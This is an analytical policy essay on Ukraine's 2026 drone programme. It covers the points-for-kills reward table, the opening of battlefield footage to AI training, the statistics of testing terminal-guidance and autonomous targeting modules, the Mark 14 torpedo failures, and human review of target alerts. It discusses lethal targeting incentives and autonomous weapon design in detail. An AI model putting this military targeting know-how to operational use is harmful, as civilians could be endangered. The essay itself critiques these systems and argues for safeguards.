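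About 95 per cent of drone units had joined the programme by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). By June more than 400 units had ordered equipment worth over 33 billion hryvnias (more than $700 million), as Delo.ua reported in *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* ("Ukrainian units have ordered over UAH 33 billion of equipment for combat points"). Units receive this equipment on top of central supplies, but they still depend on it. One serviceman said "It's like a lifeline for us" in a press report that Low (2026) reposted.

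Brave1 gives grants to manufacturers, promotes their products and verifies the hits that earn units points to spend on those products. An outside auditor who rechecked a random sample of claimed hits would make the figures more credible.

The official point values are secret, and each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The table compares the values in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s new point-based rewards system for drone operators* with those Cleave (2026) gave in The Telegraph in January. A dash means the source gives no value for that result.

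| Result | Before September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Drone operator killed | – | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | – |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | 50 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | – | 120 |

In March 2026 the ministry extended the programme to snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones. In spring it announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as many points as killing an infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The January list already had roughly that ratio, so the announcement may have confirmed an existing rate. The ministry also removed the limit on distance from the front for units that earn points by locating drone crews.

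The newest change promotes automation where the argument for it is strongest, in defence against jet-powered Shaheds. Since December 2026, air defence units with light weapons have earned five times as many points for these as for the ordinary piston-engine version. Ukrinform's *Військові отримуватимуть бали за ураження й знищення реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026) ("Soldiers will receive points for hitting and destroying jet-powered Shaheds") quotes the ministry's reason. At first only aircraft could shoot down the jet-powered drones effectively, but units now have fast interceptor drones and "autonomous turrets", and the ministry wants the points to encourage their use.

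The ministry was less selective in March, when it introduced a multiplier for "innovative use" of unmanned systems. Its statement *Updated e-Points system* does not exclude any function from the multiplier, and a unit that let software choose its targets would be innovative by most definitions. The ministry could restrict the multiplier to strikes in which a person chose the target.

### How a new value moves the drones

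Suppose a unit has 80 drones for the week and cares only about points. It needs an average of eight drones to destroy a tank and two to kill a soldier. If a target is worth *v* points and takes *n* drones, each drone earns *v*/*n* points.

| | Points per target | Drones per target | Points per drone | Result of 80 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 40 | 8 | 5 | 10 tanks, 400 points |
| Soldier, old value | 6 | 2 | 3 | 40 soldiers, 240 points |
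| Soldier, new value | 12 | 2 | 6 | 40 soldiers, 480 points |

At the old value, the unit earns the most points by hunting tanks. After the ministry doubles the value of a soldier, the unit earns the most by sending every drone after infantry. The switch comes at 10 points per soldier, where both choices earn 5 points per drone. Raising the value from 6 to 9 would have changed nothing, while raising it from 9 to 11 would have redirected all 80 drones. Real units also follow orders and attack what they can find, so the change would be less abrupt. But a ministry that adjusts values without knowing *n* cannot predict how strongly units will react.

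Recorded casualties rose, as expected, after the ministry doubled the reward for personnel in September 2025. Units reported over 18,000 soldiers eliminated that month, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. By March 2026 the monthly figure was more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, which the ministry attributed to the higher reward, according to Censor.net's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026).

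Pilots would have attacked more soldiers and fewer tanks whatever the reward. Hrytseniuk, then head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their vehicles back from the front and were relying on small groups of infantry. Once the reward for hitting a soldier doubled, units also had more reason to film and submit those hits, which raises the number of recorded hits without raising the actual number.

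### What the points leave out

Crews earn points for results that a camera can show. None of the reported point values is a deduction for killing a civilian or hitting the wrong vehicle, and a crew earns nothing for calling off a doubtful attack.

A pilot whose drone has too little battery to return might believe with probability *q* that a figure below is a soldier. A kill earns 12 points and a crash in a field earns none, so an attack raises the expected score however small *q* is. If killing a civilian carried a penalty of 120 points, an attack would raise the expected score only if 12*q* were greater than 120(1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be above about 91 per cent. Humanitarian law already requires the pilot to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the penalty would bring the unit's interest closer to its legal duty.

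A 120-point penalty for mistakes would work only if somebody saw them. Units choose which videos to upload, and no unit would submit one that lost it points. Inspectors would have to pick missions at random, including those for which the unit claimed nothing, and watch the whole recording.

A crew earns 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one, which gives it a small reason to strike again at someone who may already be out of the fight. Awarding the same points for both would remove that reason. A capture earns 120 points, ten times as much as a kill, which encourages crews to take prisoners instead.

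The Washington Post describes footage that the Spartan Brigade submitted in April 2026. A Russian soldier notices the drone at the last moment, throws up his hands and runs, and a second video shows him lying motionless. Raised hands can mean surrender, but it isn't clear that a man who keeps running has surrendered. The videos can show whether the drone hit him, but a verifier who checks only for a hit doesn't have to consider whether the attack was lawful. If rewards were distorting conduct, the archive should show more second strikes on motionless soldiers, and reports of civilian deaths should rise in the weeks after the ministry raises the reward for hitting personnel.

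### Opening the footage to companies

The points system also produces data. Units upload their claims to Delta, which supplies most of the images that companies now use to train their software. The reward values therefore probably affect what the software learns. The footage will include many valuable targets and successful attacks but few attacks that a pilot broke off.

On 12 March 2026 the Cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets companies train AI models on the ministry's data. Allies had long wanted this access because models need this data to recognise "the behaviour of people and machines on the battlefield" (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Fedorov presented the decision as part of a race with Russia.

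Companies may train models on the data but may not extract, copy or pass it on. Applicants must have no ties to Russia and must not be under sanctions. The ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days and then signs an agreement that sets where and for how long the company may use the data, how the ministry will monitor that use, and the company's liability. Ukrainian firms pay nothing. Foreign defence authorities can join by treaty or agreement, unless their state is in an excluded group, such as states under EU restrictions on arms transfers.

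The team behind Delta built the platform for this work, Avengers Labs, which opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, reports 5 million annotated frames (single images) of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including Shaheds. Press accounts that mention millions of videos make the annotated collection sound much larger. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would fill only about 56 hours. Brave1 offers companies a separate data room, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies*.

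The ministry describes two common uses for the resulting models. One is terminal guidance after an operator has picked the target. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic does not include a person's approval, the second use is an autonomous weapon system. Ukraine's stated policy rules out such systems, yet the ministry supplies training data for them. The licence agreements would be a good place to require human approval, because every company must sign one.

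The announcement also reports that software trained on this data detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This figure does not account for false alarms. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear on camera and 100 of them are military. The software would detect 70 of those. If it also flagged 5 per cent of the 900 civilian vehicles, it would add 45 false alarms, and nearly four in ten alerts would be wrong even though the detection rate was still 70 per cent.

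### The A1 centre and British support

The Defence AI Center A1, which opened in March 2026, develops military AI for the ministry and advises it on the subject. Its staff collect problems from units and write software to solve them, which the units then test in combat. Its plans include a digital model of the whole front that would propose operations to commanders. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine adopts AI on battlefield with UK support* (2026) reports that Britain backed the centre with £500,000. This is very little compared with the billions of hryvnias that units spend in points, so the centre's influence will depend on whether it can shape what the ministry buys. The centre is also badly placed to judge whether its weapons software is safe enough, because it builds that software itself.

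Britain's larger contribution came with an AI partnership that Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August. It made Britain the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs and offered Ukraine the help of British universities and companies in return, according to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. One pilot project applies Ukrainian war data outside the war, using it to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that will guard British bases against spies and "protestors".

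In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies work inside a secure perimeter, on data that Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay. Denmark signed a letter of intent on similar cooperation in November, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026).

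### Choices that come with sharing

Allied access brings Ukraine expertise and gives its partners a stake in its success. The secure perimeter protects the images, but a company that takes its trained model home also takes what the model learned from them. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* promises data safeguards and allows the results to be extended to other allies only if both states agree, but it creates no legal obligations. The separate access agreements therefore need to specify who may use a trained model and where. Ukraine might detect the theft of images through access logs, but misuse of a model is harder to detect and might come to light only when a product turned up in a country outside the agreement.

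Labelling errors spread further on a shared platform. If annotators mislabelled one frame in a hundred, 50,000 of the 5 million would be wrong, and every company that trained on them could inherit the same mistakes. A unit that checked one maker's drones against another's would then gain little. Unrelated products failing on the same object, such as a particular civilian pickup, would point to this problem. The ministry could find many of these errors sooner by having a second team label a sample without seeing the first team's answers.

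Whether to include civilians in the data is a harder choice. The ministry's list of what the data cover contains only military targets. Software needs examples of farmers, medics and family cars to learn what not to target, so removing civilians from the footage would protect their privacy but could make the weapons more dangerous to them. If civilians are kept in, companies at home and abroad will train software on images of people who never agreed to it, some of them in the last moments of their lives. The stated purpose of the anonymisation and delay is to protect personnel who are still fighting. A reasonable compromise is to keep civilians in the data under their own labels, with faces and number plates blurred. Software trained on too few civilians would tend to label people who run or carry long tools as infantry, and testers could check for this with footage of ordinary village life.

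Ukraine still depends on foreign suppliers, even though it shares battlefield data. Nearly 91 per cent of the models codified in the first eight months of 2026 were Ukrainian-made, but that figure doesn't account for where their parts came from. CSIS reports that China has banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, and that Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision software from around the world. A second British pilot project is exploring low-power AI chips for drones, which could eventually give Ukraine another source of chips. A parts shortage would probably show first as an increase in the ten-day average delivery time. Makers would then start to substitute whatever cameras and chips they could get, and recognition software trained on images from the old cameras could become less accurate even if its code stayed the same.

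## Testing autonomous weapons in a short time

Only a test can reveal such a loss of accuracy before people at the front discover it, but testing delays deployment. According to the practitioners' estimates that CSIS collected, terminal guidance raises the hit rate from roughly 15 to roughly 75 per cent. At those rates, a brigade that launches 100 drones a week would miss out on about 60 hits for every week it waits for the new module. A wartime ministry therefore needs short tests that still find the faults that matter.

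A drone that steers itself can miss its target or hit the wrong thing, such as a passing civilian car or a decoy. It may work well on a test range without jamming and fail once electronic warfare cuts its video or satellite positioning. Testers also need to know how it fails, because a drone that loses its target should come down on empty ground rather than search for another one. A software update that fixes one fault can introduce another, so a good test result applies only to the version tested.

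### What the American rules demand

The best-known peacetime standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive covers both autonomous weapon systems and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. For example, a weapon that guides itself on the final approach to a vehicle the pilot picked is semi-autonomous.

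Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic trials "against adaptive adversaries". A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. After initial operational testing, the military must test further changes to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. It must also watch for changes on the battlefield that require new tests.

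Most autonomous weapon systems also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive exempts some supervised systems from this review, including those that attack equipment rather than people to defend bases and vehicles against incoming fire.

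The directive defines failure broadly to include operator mistakes, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, so a maker cannot excuse a bad result by blaming enemy jamming. It asks the military to reduce unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels". Because it gives no number and leaves officials to set thresholds elsewhere, one tester could follow it with 30 flights and another with 3,000.

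The US directive on autonomous weapons treats urgency in a way that could be useful to Ukraine. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing duties, which are in a different section. A ministry at war could copy this and drop the committee meetings while keeping the trials. However, the senior officials also verify that the tests took place, so a waiver makes it easier for a hurried programme to skip them unnoticed.

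The directive also narrows the loophole that the word "test" creates. It treats a weapon as fielded once the military puts it into operational use, even if it is a prototype. But it still excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments", so a government could try to describe a live strike as an experiment.

All these provisions come from the directive's January 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also asked for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

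Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, in the hope that allies would close their bases to American forces. Ukraine is similarly vulnerable because it depends on foreign support.

A Senate committee took the opposite approach from the White House. Its draft defence bill would write the existing review into law, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a store of reports on failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile proposed cutting its operational test office's budget by two thirds.

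Outsiders also cannot check how strictly the Pentagon applies its rules. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive is therefore a good guide to what a test should cover, but weak evidence that American weapons have passed such a test.

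### Seven firms and one moving vehicle

In September 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry and Brave1 published the results of their largest trial of terminal guidance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes how seven companies mounted their guidance modules on multirotor drones that could carry at least two kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

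The trial was an improvement on comparing makers' own claims because every company faced the same task, the target moved, and the ministry published the pass mark. That mark lets anyone judge how much a pass means. But the trial covered only a small part of the market. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets*, dated 9 September, cites the ministry's count of more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI drones.

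The published criteria count hits and nothing else. They mention no civilian objects and no decoys.

| Question for the test | Demand in Directive 3000.09 | Published criterion in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hit? | Performs as expected in realistic conditions | Two hits in up to three attempts |
| Does it attack the wrong thing? | Design accounts for risks to non-targets | None |
| Does it withstand jamming and decoys? | Trials include realistic countermeasures | None |
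| Does it fail safely? | Breaks off or asks the operator | None |
| Does it still work after an update? | New tests confirm that safety features still work | None |

Brave1 has experience testing other drones under jamming. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes a trial in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of electronic warfare. Defence Industry Europe's *Brave1 tests FPV bomber drones for electronic warfare resistance and operational performance* reports another, in which fourteen models had to fly 10 kilometres through jamming, drop a munition on a target and return. Ground robots had to follow an unknown 10-kilometre route while the jammers kept changing frequency, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms*.

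The organisers may have left jamming out of the September scenario because terminal guidance is supposed to work without a radio link. That would be reasonable for the last 500 metres but not for the earlier part of the flight, when jamming can spoil the picture the pilot uses to pick a target. The ministry may also run further secret tests.

A bigger gap is the lack of other objects on the course, since the published scenario mentions only one vehicle. Software that follows anything that moves would pass as easily as software that can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor. The ministry says a human still makes the decision to strike, whereas LB.ua writes that the drone had to acquire the target independently. The trial cannot show whether the pilot or the software selected the target, because both would choose the only vehicle in view. A pass therefore gives no reason to trust the module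 in a wide search area, where it would have to choose among many vehicles.

The organisers could fix much of this by putting a borrowed van and tractor on the same road as the armoured vehicle. They could also add some flights with no military target, where the only correct result is no attack.

### What three flights can show

Suppose a drone hits with probability *p* on each flight, and one flight does not affect the next. A team can pass by hitting on its first two attempts, which has probability *p*², or by hitting on one of the first two and then on the third, which has probability 2*p*²(1 − *p*). The total chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table compares this rule with a longer test that requires seven hits in ten flights.

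| True hit rate | Chance of passing with 2 hits in 3 | Chance of passing with 7 hits in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 78% | 65% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Under the September rule, a system that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits only 30 per cent of the time passes in more than a fifth of cases. If the maker of the weaker system could retake the test twice without improving it, the chance of passing at least once would rise to 52 per cent, so the rules on retakes matter about as much as the pass mark.

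Even a perfect score of three hits in three attempts shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a system's hit rate is above about 37 per cent. A system with that hit rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The ministry has not published how many hits each company scored. At the same confidence level, a bare pass shows only that the hit rate is above about 14 per cent.

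Taken together, the seven results are fairly good evidence that this kind of software usually hits a lone moving vehicle under range conditions. If every system had a true hit rate of 50 per cent, six or more of the seven would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. But a buyer choosing among the six successful products learns very little from the trial about which is best.

Ten flights for each of seven companies would have meant 70 in total instead of at most 21. Even if every flight destroyed a drone and each drone cost $1,000, the drones would have cost $70,000. But the longer test rejects about a third of systems that hit 70 per cent of the time. A ministry that wants to keep those systems could lower the pass mark or add more flights.

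Testing for wrong attacks takes far more trials, because testers are looking for a rare event. If a system attacks the wrong object in a fraction *r* of cases, the chance of seeing no wrong attack in *n* trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For *r* = 1 per cent, this chance first falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials, so testers need about 300 trials without a wrong attack to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 1 per cent. If they see one wrong attack, they need about 470 trials in all to support the same conclusion. To show a rate under 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 trials without a wrong attack. After three flights without one, the rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the same confidence level.

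A ministry should consider the number of attacks when it sets a limit on the share that may be on the wrong target. At 1 per cent, 10,000 attacks a month would include about 100 such errors.

A country under attack could still run 300 trials, because they need not destroy any drones. In each trial, the software selects a target, the tester records the choice, and the pilot breaks off the approach. At ten minutes each, 300 approaches take 50 flying hours, which five drones flying in parallel could complete in ten hours. Arranging enough variety would take longer. Three hundred passes over the same van at noon amount to little more than one trial, so testers have to vary the vehicles, light, weather and angle of approach.

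Recorded video can supply some of that variety quickly, and it makes it easy to retest the software when it changes. But a recording does not react to the drone's movements, so it can test target recognition but not steering. Makers may also have trained their models on the same footage, in which case a good score would not show that the software can recognize targets in new footage. The ministry would therefore need to keep a separate collection out of Avengers Labs and use it only for tests.

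### The Mark 14 torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War having barely tested its Mark 14 submarine torpedo in the form crews would fire in combat. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* explains how peacetime thrift hid the torpedo's faults. In practice shots, the torpedo carried water instead of explosive and expelled the water at the end of its run so that it would float and the navy could recover it. Crews also set it to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damage. Nobody tested the warhead or the exploder, the device that sets off the charge. Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020) adds that the practice torpedo was lighter than a live one and so did not sink as far. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* says such tests were "bound to be misleading".

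In October 1941, staff at the navy's torpedo station in Newport took test results as a sign that the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than its setting. According to another article from the Naval Submarine League, nobody told the submarine commands at the time. Once the war began, crews reported that torpedoes were passing under enemy ships without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, dismissed the reports and blamed the crews.

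In June 1942, Charles Lockwood, an admiral who commanded submarines in Australia, tested how deep the torpedoes ran by having the submarine *Skipjack* fire one at a net 850 yards away at Albany. The torpedo was set for 10 feet but cut a hole in the net at 25 feet. The result confirmed that the crews were right about torpedoes running too deep, and the error in that shot was nearly four times what the Newport tests had suggested. The bureau conceded that the depth mechanism was faulty after its own later tests produced direct evidence of the problem.

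Once the US Navy fixed its torpedoes to run at the right depth, premature explosions and duds increased greatly, according to *H-008-3*, a history from the Naval History and Heritage Command. The submarine *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early and only lightly damaged one carrier. Part of the cause was a magnetic trigger that responded to a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field, which varies from place to place. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, the trigger worked in North American waters and failed in the Pacific. The mechanical trigger was also faulty, often bending on impact instead of firing the charge.

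A chain of faults like this can make a good repair look useless. Suppose a torpedo has to keep its depth, avoid exploding early and go off on impact, and that it manages each of these half the time. It works one time in eight. A perfect repair of the depth mechanism raises this only to one in four, and a captain who still sees three failures in every four shots may doubt that the repair worked. Guidance software can have the same problem. When jamming brings down most drones, few get close enough to show whether the software picks the right vehicle, and an improved radio link may reveal a recognition fault.

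The navy also made its own evidence less reliable. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder was faulty asked for permission to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing more torpedoes at each. Combat reports overstated success for other reasons as well. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* records that submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, but post-war analysis of Japanese records confirmed only 109, or about 13 torpedoes per ship rather than 7.

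Lockwood's engineers then tested torpedoes from wartime production, and by late 1943, almost two years after the United States entered the war, the navy had fixed the main faults.

Ukraine is unlikely to repeat the delay, because its engineers correct faults quickly. It also can't use expense to justify sparse testing, as the navy did with its torpedo, because an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. But Brave1 helps to test products that it also funds and promotes, much as the Bureau of Ordnance decided whether complaints about its own torpedo had merit.

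A drone's targeting errors are harder to notice than a submarine's failed attacks were. Submarine crews could see that their targets were still afloat, so they kept complaining. When a drone destroys the wrong truck, its camera shows a truck exploding, which gives the crew no reason to report a failure.

### Is combat the best test?

Many people in Ukraine's drone industry would say that no test range resembles the front. A range lacks the enemy's newest jammers, exhausted pilots and an opponent who changes tactics after every success. Ukraine's budget partly reflects this view. The ministry directs 80 per cent of the relevant drone funding to the systems that are most effective according to battlefield data, and 20 per cent to new technology.

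The argument is largely correct about hits. If a new Russian jammer defeats a drone, the drone's pilots know the same day, while a range test from the previous month still shows a pass. Combat also produces far more flights than any trial. It reveals friendly fire too, because the victims belong to the same army and can report it. Even so, Fedorov, then digital minister, called range testing "a crucial stage before deployment to the front" when he presented the trial of ground robots. Range tests can remove machines that do not work at all before a soldier's life depends on one.

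The ministry reports that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and the September announcement. If units went from launching 1,000 guided drones to launching 10,000, and half of them hit each time, successful strikes would rise tenfold without any gain in accuracy. The ministry would have to publish the number of launches to show whether accuracy improved.

Lost drones distort the figures further. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Video shows 45 hits and 15 misses, and the other 40 vanish. Among the flights with a known result, the hit rate is 75 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if every lost drone missed, to 85 per cent, if every one hit.

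The missing flights also probably differ from the others. Crews learn least about flights in which the software worked alone, because the jamming that breaks the link also stops the video. If the software chose wrongly in 1 per cent of the 60 flights that people could watch and 5 per cent of the 40 that they could not, the overall error rate would be 2.6 per cent, but the footage would show only 1 per cent. A second drone can film the attack, and units have a reason to send one because the points programme requires at least two videos for each claim. That incentive is weakest for attacks that a unit does not expect to claim points for.

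Some victims remain unseen even in perfect video, because a camera can show a truck burning but not who was inside. If the pilot and the software both mistook a farmer for a soldier, the report will record a dead soldier. Someone would have to visit the site to check, and after most attacks the site is under Russian control or too dangerous to reach. Decoys cause a milder version of the same problem, because a burning plywood launcher can look like a successful strike on a real one.

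Range and combat tests also differ morally. At a 1 per cent error rate, 300 approaches can be expected to produce three mistaken choices about parked vans on a range, or three wrongful attacks in combat on people who have not agreed to take part in a trial. Combat data are indispensable for learning how a weapon's performance changes over time, but collecting them is a poor and harmful way to find out whether it can distinguish civilians in the first place.

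### Releasing a weapon in stages

A ministry can combine the two kinds of evidence by introducing a weapon into combat gradually. Resolution No. 489, which allows trial purchases, already gives Ukraine much of what it needs to do this. The value of these trials depends on what the units report about the weapons and what the ministry does afterwards.

Before any live use, the range test would include civilian vehicles, decoys, jamming and lost links, and would count wrong choices as well as hits. A ministry that cannot wait for 300 approaches could start with 100. If none led to a wrong choice, the ministry could be 95 per cent confident that the wrong-choice rate is below about 3 per cent. It could then restrict the first units to places where civilians are very unlikely to be, and to targets that a pilot has picked. It would ease these limits as the number of trials without a wrong choice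 grew. Interceptor drones, which put fewer people at risk, could move through the stages faster.

During the limited release, units would log every launch, including those in which they lose contact with the drone. A useful entry would give the software version, the time and place, the pilot's intended target, the last image before the link failed and the result, if known. Drones often destroy their own records on impact, so the image has to reach the unit while the link still works. Inspectors from outside Brave1 would then review a random sample of flights and send a second drone to inspect some of the places where contact was lost.

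Each software change would trigger a new test, but the size of the test could depend on the change. After a small correction, the maker could run the new version against the ministry's withheld footage overnight and fly a few approaches the next day. A new kind of target, a different camera or permission to search a wider area would require repeating the full range test. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for a new senior review when algorithms, targets, environments or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Codifying AI modules separately would help the ministry suspend one version without grounding the drone that carries it.

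Somebody must also have the authority to withdraw a weapon. That person should not work for Brave1 or the maker, and should be able to suspend a version on the day a serious report arrives. Permanent withdrawal after a single wrong attack would be too strict, because a system that errs once in 1,000 flights, well within a limit of 1 per cent, still has a 39 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 500 flights. Pausing its use for a few days, while engineers look for the cause and check whether other products share it, would do less harm than losing a good weapon.

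None of this would work without honest reports, and the Mark 14 captains show how the ministry could lose them. Crews who expect punishment for a wrong attack or an unauthorised repair will leave it out of the log. Crews would report more to a store of near misses like the one in the Senate draft if they could disclose mistakes and improvised fixes without penalty, except where there are signs of a crime. Withdrawal orders also have to come with replacement drones, because a unit ordered to give up its only working weapons during an assault will probably keep using them and stop reporting what they hit.

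## Keeping human control over drones and targeting software

Testing reduces the number of wrong choices software makes, and armies rely on people to catch the rest. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reportedly requires a person to verify each target. The protection this gives depends on the conditions in which that person decides.

Someone who approves an attack needs a current picture of the target and its surroundings, some evidence for the label the software has given the target, and enough time to examine that evidence. They need to understand the system well enough to know when it tends to make mistakes, for example in fog or with an unfamiliar type of van. They also need to be able to stop the attack, which requires a working way to cancel it and superiors who accept that some targets will escape. If an analyst has excellent images but only five seconds to look at them, their approval is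 little more than a formality.

### A strike with terminal guidance

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, describes how such strikes work in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A reconnaissance crew finds a vehicle and reports its position. A strike pilot flies a drone there and looks for it. On some drones, software draws boxes around probable vehicles and people on the screen. The pilot selects the target or the exact point to hit, and the software takes over the steering.

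The pilot makes their main decision when locking on to a target. That decision depends heavily on earlier work by other people, because an old coordinate or a weak identification can "send a technically successful drone to the wrong place", as Andreasen puts it.

After the drone locks on, the pilot has little time to reconsider. For example, a drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second reaches its target in 20 seconds. If jamming cuts the picture 200 metres out, the pilot has 12 seconds, and a two-second video delay leaves 10. In that time the pilot would have to notice that a child has come round the corner, or that the software has switched to another car, and call off the attack. Locking on from a kilometre away doubles the flight time, but the target is smaller on the screen when the pilot chooses it.

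According to Andreasen, many experienced Ukrainian pilots prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way and can tell when the software is following the wrong thing. Inexperienced pilots gain the most from terminal guidance but are also the least likely to notice its mistakes. Their decision becomes a formality if they accept whichever target the software marks on the screen, or lock onto a blurred shape because the link is about to fail. A unit can reduce this risk by having pilots identify the target before the drone enters the jammed area, and by forbidding them to lock onto anything they haven't identified.

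### A target that starts as an alert

In the other chain, the software finds the target first. An operator using Vezha, the video module of Delta, may have 30 live drone feeds on one screen. Avengers, the AI platform built into Delta, scans the video and flags probable military equipment, taking about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. A person reviews the alert, classifies the object as far as the evidence allows, for example as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown", and publishes it on the shared map with an image, coordinates, the time and their own user name. A local commander with the authority can order an attack without asking a distant headquarters.

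*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes an attack as seen from an underground command post. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer logged the position, and within minutes three attack drones were heading there. When the first missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that the time from reporting a target to firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

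The reviewer, the commander and the pilot can each stop such an attack, but these three checks provide much less protection than they seem to if the commander and the pilot rely on the reviewer's label. The reviewer may have hesitated over a blurred image, while everyone else sees an enemy symbol on a map. Delta keeps the original image and lets crews message whoever reported the object, so they can check if they have time. The pilot can also look again through the drone's camera, which an artillery crew firing at the same coordinates can't do.

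The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that volume can turn this review into a rubber stamp, since Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Many people share the work, but one person working without a break would have 50 seconds for each asset. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, a statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports an average of more than 6,600 drone strikes a day in June 2026. If the more than 400 units that had ordered equipment through the points programme shared the strikes equally, each would have made about 16 a day, or one every hour and a half.

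For an average unit, the greater pressure probably comes from targets that disappear within minutes. Busy units face much more than the average, and attacks come in bursts. The ministry's figures omit how many people review alerts and how many alerts they reject, which would show where review is failing.

### When the target is a machine

The ministry announced in June 2026 that a company in the Brave1 cluster had automated 95 per cent of an interception, from launching the drone to destroying a Shahed. The figure is the share of the process that runs automatically, not the interceptors' success rate. Fedorov, then defence minister, said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region (Levytska, 2026, *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine*).

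It is also a poor measure of human control, which depends on what the other 5 per cent contains. In *Next-generation interceptors*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says the operator selects a target and gives the command to engage, and the drone then finds, identifies and attacks it. On this account, a person still makes the most important choice, but the drone may find and attack a different object near the one the operator picked.

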